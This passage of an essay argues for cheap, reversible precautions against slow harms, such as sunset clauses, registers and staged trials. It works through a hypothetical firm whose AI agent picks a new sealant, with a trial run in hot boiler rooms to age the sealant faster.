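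Bommasani and colleagues worry about technology that nobody can remove, while their opponents worry about rules that nobody will repeal. An expiry date would help with bad rules, since a legislature can let a rule lapse in a day, but there is no comparable way to remove a chemical from 25,000 walls. For slow harms, this difference favours early action, mainly low-cost measures. Recording where an agent's choices ended up, storing the records for decades and leaving some buildings untreated for comparison cost little if the product is safe, and nobody can do them retrospectively. A ban based on a prediction needs much stronger evidence, because it gives up all the benefits of a product that may well be harmless.

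### A trial in the boiler room

The building firm could let its agent use a new sealant in 1% of jobs, keep a register of the flats where it was used, and make the approval lapse each year unless someone renews it.

If the manufacturer's chemist has written a memo about the toxic breakdown, the firm can stop using the product on the day it finds the memo. It doesn't have to prove harm, because it can let the approval lapse. If an ageing test would reveal the breakdown, the firm can make the test a condition of the first renewal. Only about four flats would receive the sealant during the ten weeks of testing.

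If the sealant breaks down through a reaction that no chemist has described, the air in the trial flats will stay clean for twelve years. A firm that uses the product everywhere after three clean years will have put it in about 18,800 flats by the time the first one turns toxic, only a quarter fewer than with no trial.

The firm would do better to choose where the trial takes place. By the rough rule from the ageing test, a boiler room 20°C warmer than a flat would age the sealant four times as fast, so three years there would match twelve in a flat. Few people spend long in a boiler room, and the firm could test the air there every month. Real walls also have the paint, damp and cleaning products that a laboratory might leave out. The trial would still miss a reaction that heat doesn't speed up.
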